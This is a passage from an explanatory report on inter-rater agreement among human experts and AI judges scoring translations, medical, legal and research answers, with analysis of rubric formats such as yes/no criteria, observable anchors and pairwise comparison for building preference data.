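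Annotators agreed more on major errors than on minor ones, but they did not agree well on either. In the table, agreement was lowest on whether a segment contained any error at all. Most segments were long, and annotators often disagree about whether a slight imperfection counts as an error in a nearly perfect translation of several paragraphs. Almaghout and colleagues point out that minor errors matter more as translation systems improve, because they increasingly decide which of two good systems is better. AI developers are likely to face the same problem when they compare strong models.

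Kocmi and colleagues compared two teams' MQM annotations of the same English–German translations. One team marked 3.37 errors per segment and the other 0.53. About half of the errors overlapped, but only 24% overlapped with the same severity, and 10% with the same severity and category. Much of the disagreement was therefore about what counted as an error.

Older studies also found low or moderate agreement. *Fine-grained human evaluation of neural versus phrase-based machine translation* (2017) reported an average kappa of about 0.51, and cited values of 0.25 to 0.34 from a 2014 study by Lommel and colleagues. The translation systems in these studies are now obsolete, but agreement has clearly remained low with newer ones.

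Raters also differ in how heavily they penalise errors. In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), six professionals, each given a similar mix of work, marked English–German translations with MQM. Their average penalties ranged from 15% below the overall average to 23% above it. For Chinese–English, they ranged from 29% below to 26% above. These differences in severity cancel when the same rater scores both answers in a pair, but disagreements over whether an error is major or minor don't. A major error counts for 5 points and a minor one for 1, so a single such disagreement can reverse which answer ranks higher.

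Correcting an error may produce better agreement than marking it. In *Correct Me If You Can*, Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler (2020) had ten students, most of them studying translation, both mark and correct errors in translations. Agreement on the share of each sentence that students marked or changed had an alpha of 0.201 for marking and 0.542 for correcting. When students did the same sentence twice, their agreement with themselves was 0.522 for marking and 0.820 for correcting. But corrections took about five times as long, and students often rewrote translations that were already adequate. They left 26% of sentences untouched when marking and 0.3% when correcting.

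### Marking errors or giving a score

Marking errors is supposed to be more reliable than giving a single score. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) cites pairwise agreement under MQM of 0.584 for English–German and 0.412 for Chinese–English, and describes this as significantly better than agreement on scalar scores. But measured agreement depends heavily on the statistic used. *GPT-4 vs. Human Translators* (2024) calculated a kappa of 0.208 for segments from what appear to be the same English–German annotations.

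*Experts, Errors, and Context* found that the raters' expertise affected rankings of translation systems more than the rating method did. Professionals ranked the systems in much the same order whether they marked errors or gave scores, and for Chinese–English they put the two human translations in the top two places with both methods. Crowdworkers in the original competition had rated only one of the human translations, and they ranked it last of nine. The professionals' two methods agreed less on individual segments, with a rank correlation of about 0.5. That agreement is more relevant to preference labels, which compare individual answers.

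Kocmi and colleagues combined the two methods by having annotators mark major and minor errors, without categories, and then give a score from 0 to 100. Scores from two groups using this method correlated at 0.48, compared with 0.28 for two sets of MQM scores. This comparison is somewhat biased towards the new method, because the two MQM groups used different software and saw the translations in different orders. The annotators' 0 to 100 scores also matched an independent set of MQM ratings more closely than scores calculated from their error marks did. Marking errors first therefore seems useful preparation for an overall judgment, but the marks don't capture everything in that judgment.

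### How overall preferences treat errors

Raters can't penalise factual errors they don't notice, which may explain why these errors had so little weight in the overall scores that Hosking and colleagues analysed in 2023. Other people had marked the errors, so the people who gave the scores may have missed many of them. By contrast, Zhang and colleagues cite research on HelpSteer2 in which a person's rating of an answer's correctness almost perfectly matched their rating of its overall quality. The two findings are compatible if people penalise the errors they notice but miss many others. A halo effect could also produce the close match.

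The earlier experiment with assertive answers showed that a confident tone makes errors harder to notice. Hosking and colleagues also found that overall quality scores correlated at 0.68 with how assertive an answer seemed. Llama 2, which Meta had trained with reinforcement learning on human preferences, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers got similar quality scores. The researchers call this preliminary evidence that preference training increases assertiveness more than quality. The models differed in many other ways, and all are now several generations old.

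Zhang and colleagues examined why annotators preferred different answers in two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Errors contributed to 14% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Length was a more common cause, at 38% and 44%, and so was format, at 20% and 32%. A disagreement could have several causes.

These figures don't separate errors that only one rater noticed from errors that both noticed but weighted differently. A fact-check or a shared reference can fix an oversight, but resolving a difference in weight requires deciding how much such errors should count.

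### A case of high agreement on overall quality

Experts sometimes agree more on overall quality than on facts. In *LitReview Arena* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 105 researchers compared literature reviews on topics they knew, written by humans and AI systems. For each pair, they chose the better review overall and on four specific qualities, or answered "tie" or "both bad". The table shows how often experts agreed, alongside the gap between the best- and worst-rated systems. The ratings come from a Bradley–Terry model and use chess's Elo scale, on which a gap of 400 points normally means the higher-rated system wins 91% of the time.

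| Quality | Agreement between experts | Gap between best and worst system |
|---|---|---|
| Overall utility | 86.1% | 1,269 |
| Coverage of the literature | 83.3% | 1,351 |
| Structure | 63.9% | 977 |
| Suggestions for research | 55.6% | 1,052 |
| Whether citations support the claims | 55.6% | 1,012 |

Agreement was highest on the two qualities with the widest gaps between systems. If every pair of systems were compared equally often and nobody chose a tie, the ratings for overall utility would predict agreement of about 82%, close to the observed 86%. Much of the observed agreement is therefore expected because the reviews being compared were so unequal. For two of the better systems, GPT-5.2 and Sonar Deep Research, which were 163 points apart, the same calculation predicts only 60% agreement. A developer who collects preferences between two answers from one strong model should expect agreement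 closer to 60%.

The wording of the question may also have helped. Experts had to choose which review a researcher would rather use as a starting point, so they all had the same reader and purpose in mind.

Experts agreed on citations only 56% of the time. The same calculation predicts about 76% from the ratings, so closely matched systems don't explain the low agreement. Experts had to open the cited papers to judge citations properly, and two experts who checked different papers would have found different errors. They may also have chosen "tie" or "both bad" more often, which would lower the rate if agreement required the same choice. Zhao and colleagues don't say how they counted ties in these figures. The sample was probably small, since all five rates are multiples of 1/36. With 36 comparisons, the margin of error on 56% would be about 16 points. None of the rates is corrected for chance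 agreement.

### When judgments of fact are more reliable

Experts are likely to agree more about facts than about overall quality when they judge one specific claim against the same reference and can abstain when the claim is outside their field. MedQADE met these conditions. Abu Ahmad and colleagues also gave both annotators the same sources, but many of the claims were too vague to settle using those sources.

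Judgments of fact lose this advantage when raters have to find the errors themselves, especially in long answers with few obvious mistakes, or when "correctness" includes how serious an error is.

Overall judgments can be very reliable when one obvious fault decides most of them. Almaghout and colleagues found that alpha for overall translation scores was below 0.667 for nearly all languages and types of text in a 2025 competition. It was above 0.90 for English to Egyptian Arabic, because about 60% of the translations were in Modern Standard Arabic instead and annotators consistently scored these zero.

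A developer can make facts easier to judge by splitting answers into single claims, giving every physician the same formulary, and asking about severity separately. This won't catch omissions, which are hard to agree on even when raters look for them. In the same competition, F1 was 0.20 for missing content, against 0.45 for marked errors in general. The earlier answer that overlooked the paracetamol in a cold remedy might contain no false sentence, so physicians who check it claim by claim could all mark it correct.

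## How physicians agree when they mark AI answers against yes/no criteria

In HealthBench, a medical test for AI models that OpenAI released in 2025, physicians list what a good answer should contain and what it should avoid, and raters mark each item as met or not met. The raters don't have to decide what a 3 out of 5 means or how to weigh warmth against accuracy. Even so, physicians who marked the same item on the same answer disagreed more than a fifth of the time.

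### How HealthBench scores an answer

HealthBench contains 5,000 health conversations and more than 48,000 criteria, according to *HealthBench*, Inspect Evals' documentation for a UK government version of the test. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026), an audit of Google's AI search summaries, gives two examples. "States that antibiotics do not treat viral infections" adds 7 points, and "Recommends a double-dose of warfarin after missing a dose" subtracts 8, because too much warfarin, a blood thinner, can cause bleeding.

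Suppose a user with a cold asks whether leftover antibiotics would help, and the desirable criteria add up to 20 points. An answer that makes the point about viral infections (worth 7), meets another criterion worth 5 and has a fault worth −4 scores (7 + 5 − 4) / 20 = 0.40. The rubric fixes the weights, so two people who mark every criterion the same way will get the same score.

The AI model GPT-4.1 does the routine marking, one criterion at a time. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) reproduces the model's instructions. If a criterion has several parts, the answer must meet all of them, but a list that follows "such as" only gives examples. When a criterion carries negative points, "met" means the answer has the fault the criterion describes. Without such rules, two careful raters could easily mark the same answer differently.

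OpenAI checked GPT-4.1's marks by having physicians mark answers against 34 "consensus" criteria, which physicians had agreed were important and which apply to many conversations. These marks are the main evidence on how well physicians agree, but they don't cover most of the test. In the part of HealthBench that Agnoli and colleagues used, 85% of the criteria each applied to only one conversation. Many of those may be easier to check than the shared criteria, which cover broad behaviour such as asking for missing information.

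### How often two physicians agree

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reanalysed 60,896 marks by 186 physicians across 29,511 cases. A case is one criterion applied to one answer in one conversation. Most cases had two raters, and raters disagreed on 22.5% of all cases.

HealthBench reports 55% to 75% agreement between physicians, about the same as between physicians and GPT-4.1. That range looks too low for raters who were unanimous in 77.5% of cases. The figures are probably macro-F1 scores, which Borgohain and Mariathas give as 0.57 to 0.73 across the benchmark's themes. Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for "met" and one for "not met". Unlike raw agreement, it counts the rarer mark as much as the more common one.

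Physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so they would often agree by chance. Two raters who guessed at that rate would disagree on 2 × 0.77 × 0.23 = 35% of cases. Pairs of physicians actually disagreed on about 22%, which gives:

kappa ≈ 1 − 0.22 / 0.35 = 0.37

This is an approximation, because it treats all the physicians as having the same pass rate. Macro-F1 gives a way to check it. If two raters disagree on a share d of cases and each marks a share p as met, the F1 scores are 1 − d/(2p) for "met" and 1 − d/(2(1 − p)) for "not met". Averaging them gives:

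macro-F1 = 1 − d / (4p(1 − p)) = (1 + kappa) / 2

Raters who guess get a macro-F1 of 0.5, not 0. Agnoli and colleagues calculated a macro-F1 of 0.681 between physicians on a random sample of 3,000 cases, which corresponds to a kappa of 0.36.

Even the kappa of 0.37 probably overstates agreement, because it pools 34 criteria with different pass rates. Pooling the five dimensions of VERA-MH, the suicide-risk rubric, causes the same problem. Borgohain and Mariathas report the variance between criteria, and removing it lowers the disagreement expected by chance to about 30% and kappa to a little under 0.3.

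### What the 81.8% residual contains

Borgohain and Mariathas also divided the variance in the marks by source. Physician identity explained 2.4%, criterion identity explained 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% was residual. The small share for physician identity means that the physicians were about equally strict, unlike the three psychiatrists who scored replies on boundaries. Correcting for differences in strictness would therefore hardly improve agreement.

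The residual includes differences between individual cases as well as disagreement, because Borgohain and Mariathas's model has no term for the case. They nevertheless equate the residual with pattern noise and occasion noise, the terms in *Noise* for rater-by-item interaction and inconsistency within one person. If physicians always agreed with each other and half of all answers met each criterion, neither the physician nor the criterion would predict a mark, so the residual would be 100% without any disagreement.

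The published figures allow a rough correction. If we code marks as 0 and 1, the variance between marks on the same case is half the rate at which pairs of marks disagree, or 0.220 / 2 = 0.110. Physician severity accounts for 0.004 of that, which leaves 0.106 for interaction and occasion noise. The residual is 0.148, so the remaining 0.042 must come from differences between answers that physicians marked consistently.

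| Source of variance in the marks | Share |
|---|---|
| Some criteria are met more often than others | 15.8% |
| Some answers meet a criterion and others don't | about 23% |
| Physician severity | 2.4% |
| Interaction and occasion noise | about 59% |

Over a quarter of the residual is therefore the signal the marks are supposed to capture. The rest is still the largest component. A model with a term for each case could estimate this split in the residual properly, since every case has at least two marks.

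Borgohain and Mariathas contrast their 2.4% with an ICC of 0.43 between clinicians who used rating scales, and suggest that the yes/no format may hide some of the variance. But the 2.4% is the share of variance due to severity, while an ICC is the share due to the items, so the two are not directly comparable. The nearest equivalent to an ICC here is the sum of the first two rows, about 0.39.

No physician marked the same case twice, so it's unknown how much of the 59% comes from stable differences of opinion and how much from individual physicians' inconsistency. Borgohain and Mariathas suspect that inconsistency is a large part. They cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined breast biopsies with atypia, a borderline abnormality, repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

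### What makes physicians split

The value-laden share of a criterion predicted disagreement but explained only about 1% of the variation. Borgohain and Mariathas tested this using three AI models, which classified each part of the 34 criteria as factual, procedural or value-laden. Of the seven groups of criteria, hedging had the lowest disagreement, at 19.2%, even though its wording can seem open to interpretation. For example, one HealthBench criterion in *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (2025) asks whether an answer expresses "the wrong level of uncertainty". Criteria about seeking context had the highest disagreement, at 30.0%.

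This is a weak test of the view that experts agree on facts and disagree on values. The models classified 70% of the parts as value-laden, which left few factual criteria for comparison. The models also agreed only moderately with each other (kappa of 0.43). Finally, the data exclude criteria used in only one conversation, which include most of the criteria that state a specific medical fact.

Missing information had a much larger effect. For 8,526 cases, physicians had already classified the uncertainty in the user's question in a separate group decision.

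| Uncertainty in the question | Cases | Physicians split | Odds of a split, relative to none |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | – |
| Only true medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 (0.82–1.25) |
| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 (2.13–3.06) |

Physicians can apparently recognize when medicine has no settled answer and agree on whether a reply admits it. But when the user leaves something out, each physician may fill the gap differently, like the earlier pair who pictured different people taking paracetamol. A second set of tags showed a similar pattern, with physicians disagreeing on 35.3% of cases that had too little context and 25.8% of cases that had enough.

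Adding the missing details to a question should therefore improve agreement, although nobody in this study tested this by adding details and having physicians mark again. Questions with missing context may also differ in other ways, including which criteria apply to them. Real users often leave out their age, medication or other illnesses. If a developer removes such questions from a dataset, the labels will be more reliable, but the model will get less training in asking for missing details.

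Borgohain and Mariathas point out that missing context explains only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement. This figure understates the effect, because whether two raters disagree depends partly on which physicians are chosen. If 30% of all physicians would mark a criterion as not met in a given case, a random pair will disagree 42% of the time, and no description of the case could predict which pairs. A rise in disagreement from 13% to 28% matters to anyone collecting labels, even if most individual disagreements remain unpredictable.

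Raters disagreed most on borderline answers. Disagreement was 38.5% for answers with pass rates below one half and 1.9% for those that passed almost unanimously. Part of this difference is arithmetic, because the same marks determine both the pass rate and the disagreement, and an answer that nearly everyone passes can have little disagreement. When the researchers left each case out of its own pass rate calculation, the pass rate still predicted disagreement but explained only 3% of it.

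If these splits are mostly close calls, they do little harm to a reward model, for the reasons given earlier about close pairs. But the votes are the only evidence that an answer is borderline, and an answer with a dangerous mistake that half the physicians overlooked would produce the same split.

Other features did little to predict which cases physicians would dispute. Physicians did not agree more on cases in their apparent specialty, which the researchers inferred from the cases each physician was assigned. Removing the seven most unusual physicians changed the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. A model that used features such as the length of the answer and the wording of the criterion ranked a split case above a unanimous one 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

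### Whether implied advice counts

The HealthBench marks cover only shared criteria, but a Chinese benchmark, *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), has evidence on rubrics written for particular cases. Physicians wrote 30 yes/no criteria for each of its 2,500 medical cases, mixing general requirements with specific ones such as drug doses and laboratory thresholds. Two separate groups, of 90 and 45 physicians, then marked the same answers by 11 AI models to 250 of the cases, which produced 82,500 matched pairs of marks.

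Macro-F1 between the groups averaged 0.772 and ranged from 0.706 to 0.837, depending on which model had written the answers. The groups marked criteria as met at similar rates (51% and 54%), so the formula above applies reasonably well and gives kappas of 0.41 to 0.67, averaging 0.54. Agreement was better than on HealthBench, plausibly because the criteria were concrete. But each group also had people who checked the marks, and pooling criteria with different pass rates inflates these figures too.

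Agreement was lowest for answers by Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, even though Claude Opus 4.6 had the third-highest score on the benchmark. In the cases with the worst agreement, Zheng and colleagues found answers that were medically sensible but left important points implicit. In one case, a patient with long-standing diabetes had chest tightness, breathlessness and near-fainting. Claude Opus 4.6 identified the main dangers, but the disputed criteria required explicit instructions, such as when to call for emergency help and a warning not to adjust medication alone. Macro-F1 for that answer was 0.253, compared with 0.921 for Grok 4.1 Fast's answer to the same case.

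Guessing gives about 0.5, so a score of 0.253 suggests that one group marked most criteria as met and the other marked most as not met. A single disagreement about whether implied advice counts can apparently change many of an answer's 30 marks at once. Adding more criteria won't average out such an error, just as it can't remove a halo effect.

A written rule could settle the matter. For example, the instructions for the benchmark's AI grader require an answer to demonstrate a behaviour clearly. But someone has to choose the rule, and a strict one favours answers that spell everything out, even when the reader doesn't need it.

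### Agreeing on which criteria to use

The discussion so far covers whether physicians agree on how to apply a rubric someone else wrote, which is separate from whether they agree on what the rubric should contain.

*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) measured experts' agreement on both the criteria and the marking in law and finance. Professionals wrote 1,100 tasks with 19,356 weighted criteria, and an independent expert then judged whether each criterion was accurate, relevant and well constructed. The second expert accepted 93.9% of the criteria, leaving about one disputed criterion per task. When two experts marked AI answers to 101 of the tasks against the criteria, kappa was 0.589.

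The first figure can't be compared with the second, because it isn't corrected for chance and the experts accepted nearly every criterion. It was also measured after other experts had reviewed and edited the rubrics. More importantly, accepting a criterion is easier than thinking of it. A lawyer may agree that an answer should mention a filing deadline without having considered it essential, and may have wanted three other points that the rubric omits, but the check didn't cover omissions.

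A better test is to have two experts write rubrics separately and see whether both rubrics give the same answers higher scores. Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) did this in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, which studied software that turns recordings of medical appointments into notes. For each of 823 appointments, two of the 20 participating clinicians independently wrote a rubric, typically with five weighted criteria. An AI model then used each rubric to score the same ten notes.

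The researchers compared the two rubrics' rankings of the notes using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The median tau ranged from 0.38 to 0.57 across the seven versions of the software they tested. If there are no ties, the two rubrics put 69% to 79% of pairs of notes in the same order, where chance would give 50%. The InstructGPT labelers, who had general written instructions but no criteria for each particular case, agreed on about 73% of pairs. The texts are too different for a direct comparison, but letting each expert write a rubric doesn't guarantee high agreement.

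The AI scorer was very consistent, so most of the disagreement must come from the rubrics themselves. Several features of the study probably raised agreement. Every rubric had to include one criterion on completeness and one on avoiding repetition, and clinicians could start from a ready-made draft. The researchers also kept only the rubrics that reliably scored their author's favorite note above the author's least favorite, which was just over half of the 5,797. The company that makes the software funded the work.

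Agreement fell as the software improved. Median tau was 0.47 to 0.57 for the first four versions, whose notes had median scores of about 84%, and 0.38 to 0.43 for the last three, whose notes had median scores of about 95%. The clinicians wrote the rubrics only once, so their standards can't have drifted between versions. The later notes were just more alike, and one clinician described separating the best from the worst as finding "a distinction without meaningful difference".

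An experiment with AI judges suggests that separately written rubrics would be more alike if their writers first agreed on what to assess. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026), the judges' scores correlated at about 0.24 when each judge wrote its own rubric. Giving them the same list of dimensions to assess, without any criteria, more than doubled the correlation. Sharing the whole rubric raised it to about 0.62. Physicians may not behave like AI models, but a developer could cheaply test whether agreeing on a list of topics first has the same effect on them.

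Two rubrics can differ without either being wrong. *Position* (2026), a paper on whether medical AI improves patients' outcomes, relied mostly on an AI model to check medical guidelines against the criteria of HealthBench Professional, a later version of the test that covers clinicians' own questions. It reported that the guidelines supported 881 of the 985 clinical criteria (89%) and contradicted 28, so physicians seem to write mostly correct criteria. But a guideline contains many more correct statements than a rubric has room for, so physicians still have to choose which ones an answer must include.

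Physicians may also ask for more in their criteria than they would say themselves. Zheng and colleagues had physicians write answers to 285 of their cases, and other physicians marked these against the rubrics. On average, the answers met 34% of the criteria. According to Inspect Evals, physicians working without AI scored only 0.13 on HealthBench, where completeness is the largest category of criteria. Some of the physicians' answers were no doubt too brief. The rubrics may also reward thoroughness in the way examination checklists do, and the scores alone don't show how much each factor contributed to the low results.

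## Tests of rubric formats on the same AI answers

Experts may agree with each other more when using one rubric than another because the rubric is better or because the answers are easier to judge. Experiments that keep the answers the same and change only the rating method can separate these explanations. Few such experiments use human experts, and much of the evidence on individual rubric features comes from AI judges.

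### Lawyers with a rubric and lawyers choosing between answers

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 51 practising lawyers judge AI answers to 30 legal tasks, such as rebutting a court brief or drawing up a checklist for a share purchase. Legal experts wrote a separate rubric of 2 to 26 criteria for each task, and other experts reviewed it. The rubrics awarded points for content, structure and style and deducted them for faults such as invented material.

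The researchers wanted a measure of quality that didn't depend on either rating method, so they told Claude Opus 4.6 to write answers at an "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" level on six qualities, including analytical depth, precision and nuance. For each task, a lawyer saw one answer from each level. The lawyer either scored all three with the rubric or chose the better answer in each of the three possible pairs, with no option to call a tie. The method alternated from one task to the next.

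| | Rubric | Pairwise choice |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments that favoured the higher level (ties count as half) | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Rank correlation with the intended order, after pooling lawyers | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Median time per judgment | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

The gap is much larger in the second row because pooling helped only the pairwise comparisons. About 17 lawyers judged each pair of levels on each task. If each of them independently favours the better level 67% of the time, a majority of the 17 will favour it about 93% of the time. Pooling rubric scores also removes random error, but the average then reflects whatever the rubric rewards, which in this case had little to do with the intended differences.

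Length explains much of the lawyers' success with pairs. The higher-level answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of comparisons. In a follow-up, 12 of the lawyers judged 300 pairs again after the researchers had replaced the weaker answer with a new version that was longer than the excellent one. The share of choices for the excellent answer fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. Yang and colleagues split the original advantage over guessing into a part that goes with length, L, and a remainder, Q:

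0.703 = 0.5 + Q + L

0.437 = 0.5 + Q − L

This gives L = 0.133 and Q = 0.070, so about two-thirds of the advantage was associated with length. If the answers had been equally long, the lawyers would have chosen the excellent answer about 57% of the time, not far above the 54% for rubrics. The comparison is rough, because the 57% covers only pairs that included an excellent answer, and the lawyers never scored the lengthened answers with the rubric. The calculation also assumes that rewriting the weaker answer changed only its length. A longer legal analysis may be better, so the result doesn't prove that the lawyers were biased.

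The most senior lawyers gained least from comparing pairs. Those with at least 20 years' experience favoured the higher level in 55.7% of their pairwise choices and 50.6% of their rubric comparisons. They may have cared less about length or disagreed with the researchers about what makes legal work excellent.

The experiment provides more evidence about validity than about reliability, because the researchers generated 50 versions of each answer and two lawyers rarely saw the same one. Two lawyers scored the same answer with the rubric 206 times, with an inter-rater reliability of 0.442, but they compared the same pair of answers only three times. When two lawyers compared the same two levels on the same task, they favoured the same level 55.3% of the time. Two people who each independently favoured the higher level 67% of the time would agree 56% of the time, so the lawyers seem to have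 shared little beyond a general tendency to favour the higher level.

The individual criteria show why the rubrics separated the levels so poorly. On a single criterion, answers from two different levels earned the same points about three-quarters of the time. Excellent answers earned more points than intermediate ones in 14.1% of comparisons and fewer in 10.5%. In five rubrics that the researchers examined closely, 67 of the 84 items matched one of the six qualities, mostly completeness. An answer can mention every required point without saying anything perceptive.

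### Pairs and scores from the same experts

In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, the same experts scored Chinese paintings individually and judged them in pairs, so their agreement under the two methods can be compared directly. The result may not carry over to text. Five specialists in each of three kinds of painting scored 50 works from 1 to 5 on several qualities. After two days' rest, they compared 612 pairs of the same works.

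The earlier correlations showed that experts came somewhat closer to the panel's consensus with pairs than with scores. But each expert's ranking used 612 judgments when it came from pairs and only 50 when it came from scores. A fairer test converts the scores into choices on the same 612 pairs, counting equal scores as ties. In that test, agreement was higher for direct comparison (Fleiss' kappa of 0.373) than for converted scores (0.306), but most of the disagreement remained.

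Comparing pairs required more judgments and took the 15 experts about 108 hours in total, while scoring took 7. One expert's ranking from pairs, which took about seven hours, correlated at 0.860 with the full panel's ranking from pairs. The average of three experts' scores, which took them less than an hour and a half combined, correlated at 0.910 with the full panel's ranking from scores. A developer who wants to rank a fixed set of answers may therefore do better to have several raters score them than to have one rater compare hundreds of pairs.

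That reasoning doesn't apply to most preference datasets, which need only one comparison per pair. The experts typically took 21 to 28 seconds to compare two paintings and 12 to 46 seconds to score one.

### Experts' rankings and their own part scores

Asking the same expert to score the parts of each answer and rank the answers overall can show whether experts combine the parts differently. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) did this in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* for reports by AI systems that search the scientific literature and summarize it with citations.

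In the first stage, five experts ranked sets of three reports by overall quality, with two experts ranking each set. The two experts agreed on 55.0% of pairs of reports, if a pair that only one of them called a tie counts as a disagreement. Hwang and colleagues report 82.9% agreement when such pairs get half credit, but half credit could raise the figure to at most 77.5%. The 82.9% figure would make sense if these pairs got full credit, which would mean that the experts chose opposite reports in about 17% of pairs.

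Agreement was 73.1% for the two systems that differed most in quality but only 55.3% for the two best systems. The raters and instructions were the same, so the difference came from the choice of systems.

In later stages, experts flagged irrelevant paragraphs, rated how well each report covered the topic, and checked some of its citations before ranking the reports. How closely their rankings matched their scores on these separate criteria varied by expert. One expert's rankings followed relevance and coverage most closely, and another's followed relevance and whether citations supported the claims. This would happen if the experts weighted the criteria differently. However, no expert contributed more than 30 pairs, from ten questions, which is probably too few to estimate anyone's weights well.

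An AI judge's coverage scores matched the experts' overall preferences in about 25% of pairs but matched the experts' own coverage ratings in 58% to 60%. This is clearer evidence that an overall preference can't replace a separate score for a quality such as coverage. Collecting the separate scores roughly doubled the time for three reports, from 45–50 minutes to 90.

### Yes/no or graded marks

*ResearchRubrics* (2025) makes the most direct comparison of yes/no and graded marks, though it measures agreement between people and AI judges, not between experts. Human annotators and three AI judges marked research reports against the same criteria, first with three levels, which allowed partial credit, and then with two. Agreement, measured by macro-F1, averaged about 0.55 with three levels and 0.73 with two.

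Some of the yes/no format's gain comes from having fewer marks to choose from, since guessing gives a macro-F1 of about 0.5 with two equally common marks but about 0.33 with three. If the marks were equally common, the results would correspond to kappas of about 0.46 for yes/no and 0.32 for three levels. The yes/no format would still score higher, but by a smaller margin than in macro-F1.

Human raters can agree very well on yes/no criteria when the questions have settled answers. For *BLUEX v2* (2026), two reviewers marked AI answers to Brazilian university entrance exams and agreed on 94.5% of 200 marks, with a kappa of 0.82. They didn't try a graded scale, so the high agreement may be due more to the exam questions than to the yes/no format. Physicians marking yes/no criteria for HealthBench agreed much less.

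Fewer levels aren't always better. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared several numerical scales and found that human and AI ratings matched best on a 0 to 5 scale and worst on a 0 to 10 scale. In Gupta and Chandwani's *LH-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on office work, an AI judge's verdicts on teaching videos matched human preferences in 46.5% of comparisons with a three-point scale and 52.0% with a five-point scale. The three-point scale produced about twice as many ties. Two answers that both pass every yes/no criterion are also tied, and a tie provides no information about which answer a reward model should score higher.

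Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, warn against assuming that a criterion is reliable because of its type. They had an AI judge assess 100 chatbot conversations. It gave the same mark as the reference label 87% of the time on factual accuracy, a yes/no criterion, but only 38% to 58% of the time on four graded criteria. Yet kappa was higher for naturalness, a graded criterion (0.72), than for accuracy (0.64), because the version of kappa used for graded marks gives credit for near misses. A developer could therefore make either format look more reliable by choosing the statistic.

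### One fact per criterion

A criterion such as "states the dose and warns about alcohol" leaves a rater unsure how to score an answer that does only one of the two. Splitting it into two yes/no questions removes that problem. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of rubrics for language models, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) call such questions "atomic" and associate them with tasks where each item has an objective check, such as factual accuracy.

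The human evidence comes from studies that split the answer into smaller parts instead of splitting the criterion. In *LongEval* (2023), people judged whether summaries were faithful to their sources, either as a whole or in small units. They agreed with each other more when judging small units. Part of the improvement may come from averaging many verdicts, as in the earlier ten-criterion example.

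*CQA-Eval* (2025) had experts rate answers to clinical questions, either whole or sentence by sentence, for correctness, relevance and whether they communicated risks. The researchers concluded that correctness suits sentence-by-sentence rating. The experts said they could rate more accurately this way, but found it harder when a sentence depended on its context. It also took 460 seconds per answer, compared with 239 for whole answers. Rating only three sentences took about as long as rating whole answers, without reducing agreement. That makes sense for estimating how often a system makes errors, but not for safety checks, because a dangerous dose could be in a sentence that nobody rated.

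The two formats also ranked the AI systems differently, so a developer who changes the format to improve agreement may also change which system ranks first. The researchers suggest that sentence ratings may reduce the influence of an answer's length.

### Observable anchors

Agreement may improve when a rubric's levels describe something a rater can find in the text, but the main experiment on this used AI judges. Gupta and Chandwani had three AI models use two rubrics to score 92 attempts by AI agents to turn a design file into a working website. The first rubric had eight criteria written by an AI model, with generic levels from "Inadequate" to "Expert". The second had four criteria written by front-end engineers, with levels the judges could check in the record of the agent's work. For example, to earn a 4 for handling colours and fonts, an agent had to put these settings in a shared file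 before building any components.

| Kappa between AI judges | Generic anchors | Observable anchors |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Claude | 0.44 | 0.65 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.31 | 0.52 |
| Claude and GPT | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Average | 0.46 | 0.60 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from Gemini agreeing more with the other two judges. Claude and GPT already agreed fairly well, and their agreement barely changed. The rubrics also differed in author, number of criteria and coverage, so the anchors may not have caused the improvement.

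Although the AI judges agreed better with each other, they barely agreed with a human expert on individual attempts. Their kappa with the expert was 0.08 for the finished website and 0.06 for the process scores. The low process figure is less surprising, because the expert compared finished websites without seeing how the agents had built them.

Observable anchors are still a sensible choice for human raters and might have prevented much of the psychiatrists' disagreement about boundaries, but an experiment with experts is needed to find out.

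### Case-specific wording, context and weights

The evidence on case-specific wording is indirect. The reviews of medical records suggested that criteria naming a specific fact are easier to check, but their author may choose the wrong facts. For example, experts wrote the lawyers' rubrics for each task, and those rubrics still missed most of the intended differences in quality. A general criterion leaves room for a strength or fault that nobody anticipated, but it leads to more disagreement about what it covers.

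No experiment yet shows that adding context makes experts agree more. The evidence for it comes from HealthBench, where physicians disagreed about twice as often when a question lacked information. In the study of research reports, some experts wrote the questions and so knew exactly what the reader needed. An AI judge's overall scores matched their preferences in 57% of pairs, compared with 65% for experts who had picked questions near their own field. The difference could be due to chance, but it doesn't suggest that fuller context brings an expert's verdict closer to everyone else's. Still, stating the context for all raters takes little effort and prevents them from imagining different readers.

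Fixed weights stop raters from combining the parts in different ways, but can produce a poor total. When GPT-5.4 applied the lawyers' rubrics, intermediate answers earned an average of 9.4 points, good ones 9.9 and excellent ones 10.3. Deductions also rose, from 1.9 to 2.3 to 3.0, perhaps because longer answers give a judge more to criticize, so the totals were almost the same at 7.5, 7.6 and 7.3. Without deductions, the excellent answers outscored the intermediate ones on 83% of tasks instead of 37%. For the human lawyers, the same change raised the figure only from 57% to 63%. A developer who checks the weights with an AI judge may therefore fix a problem that human raters don't have.

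### Rater training

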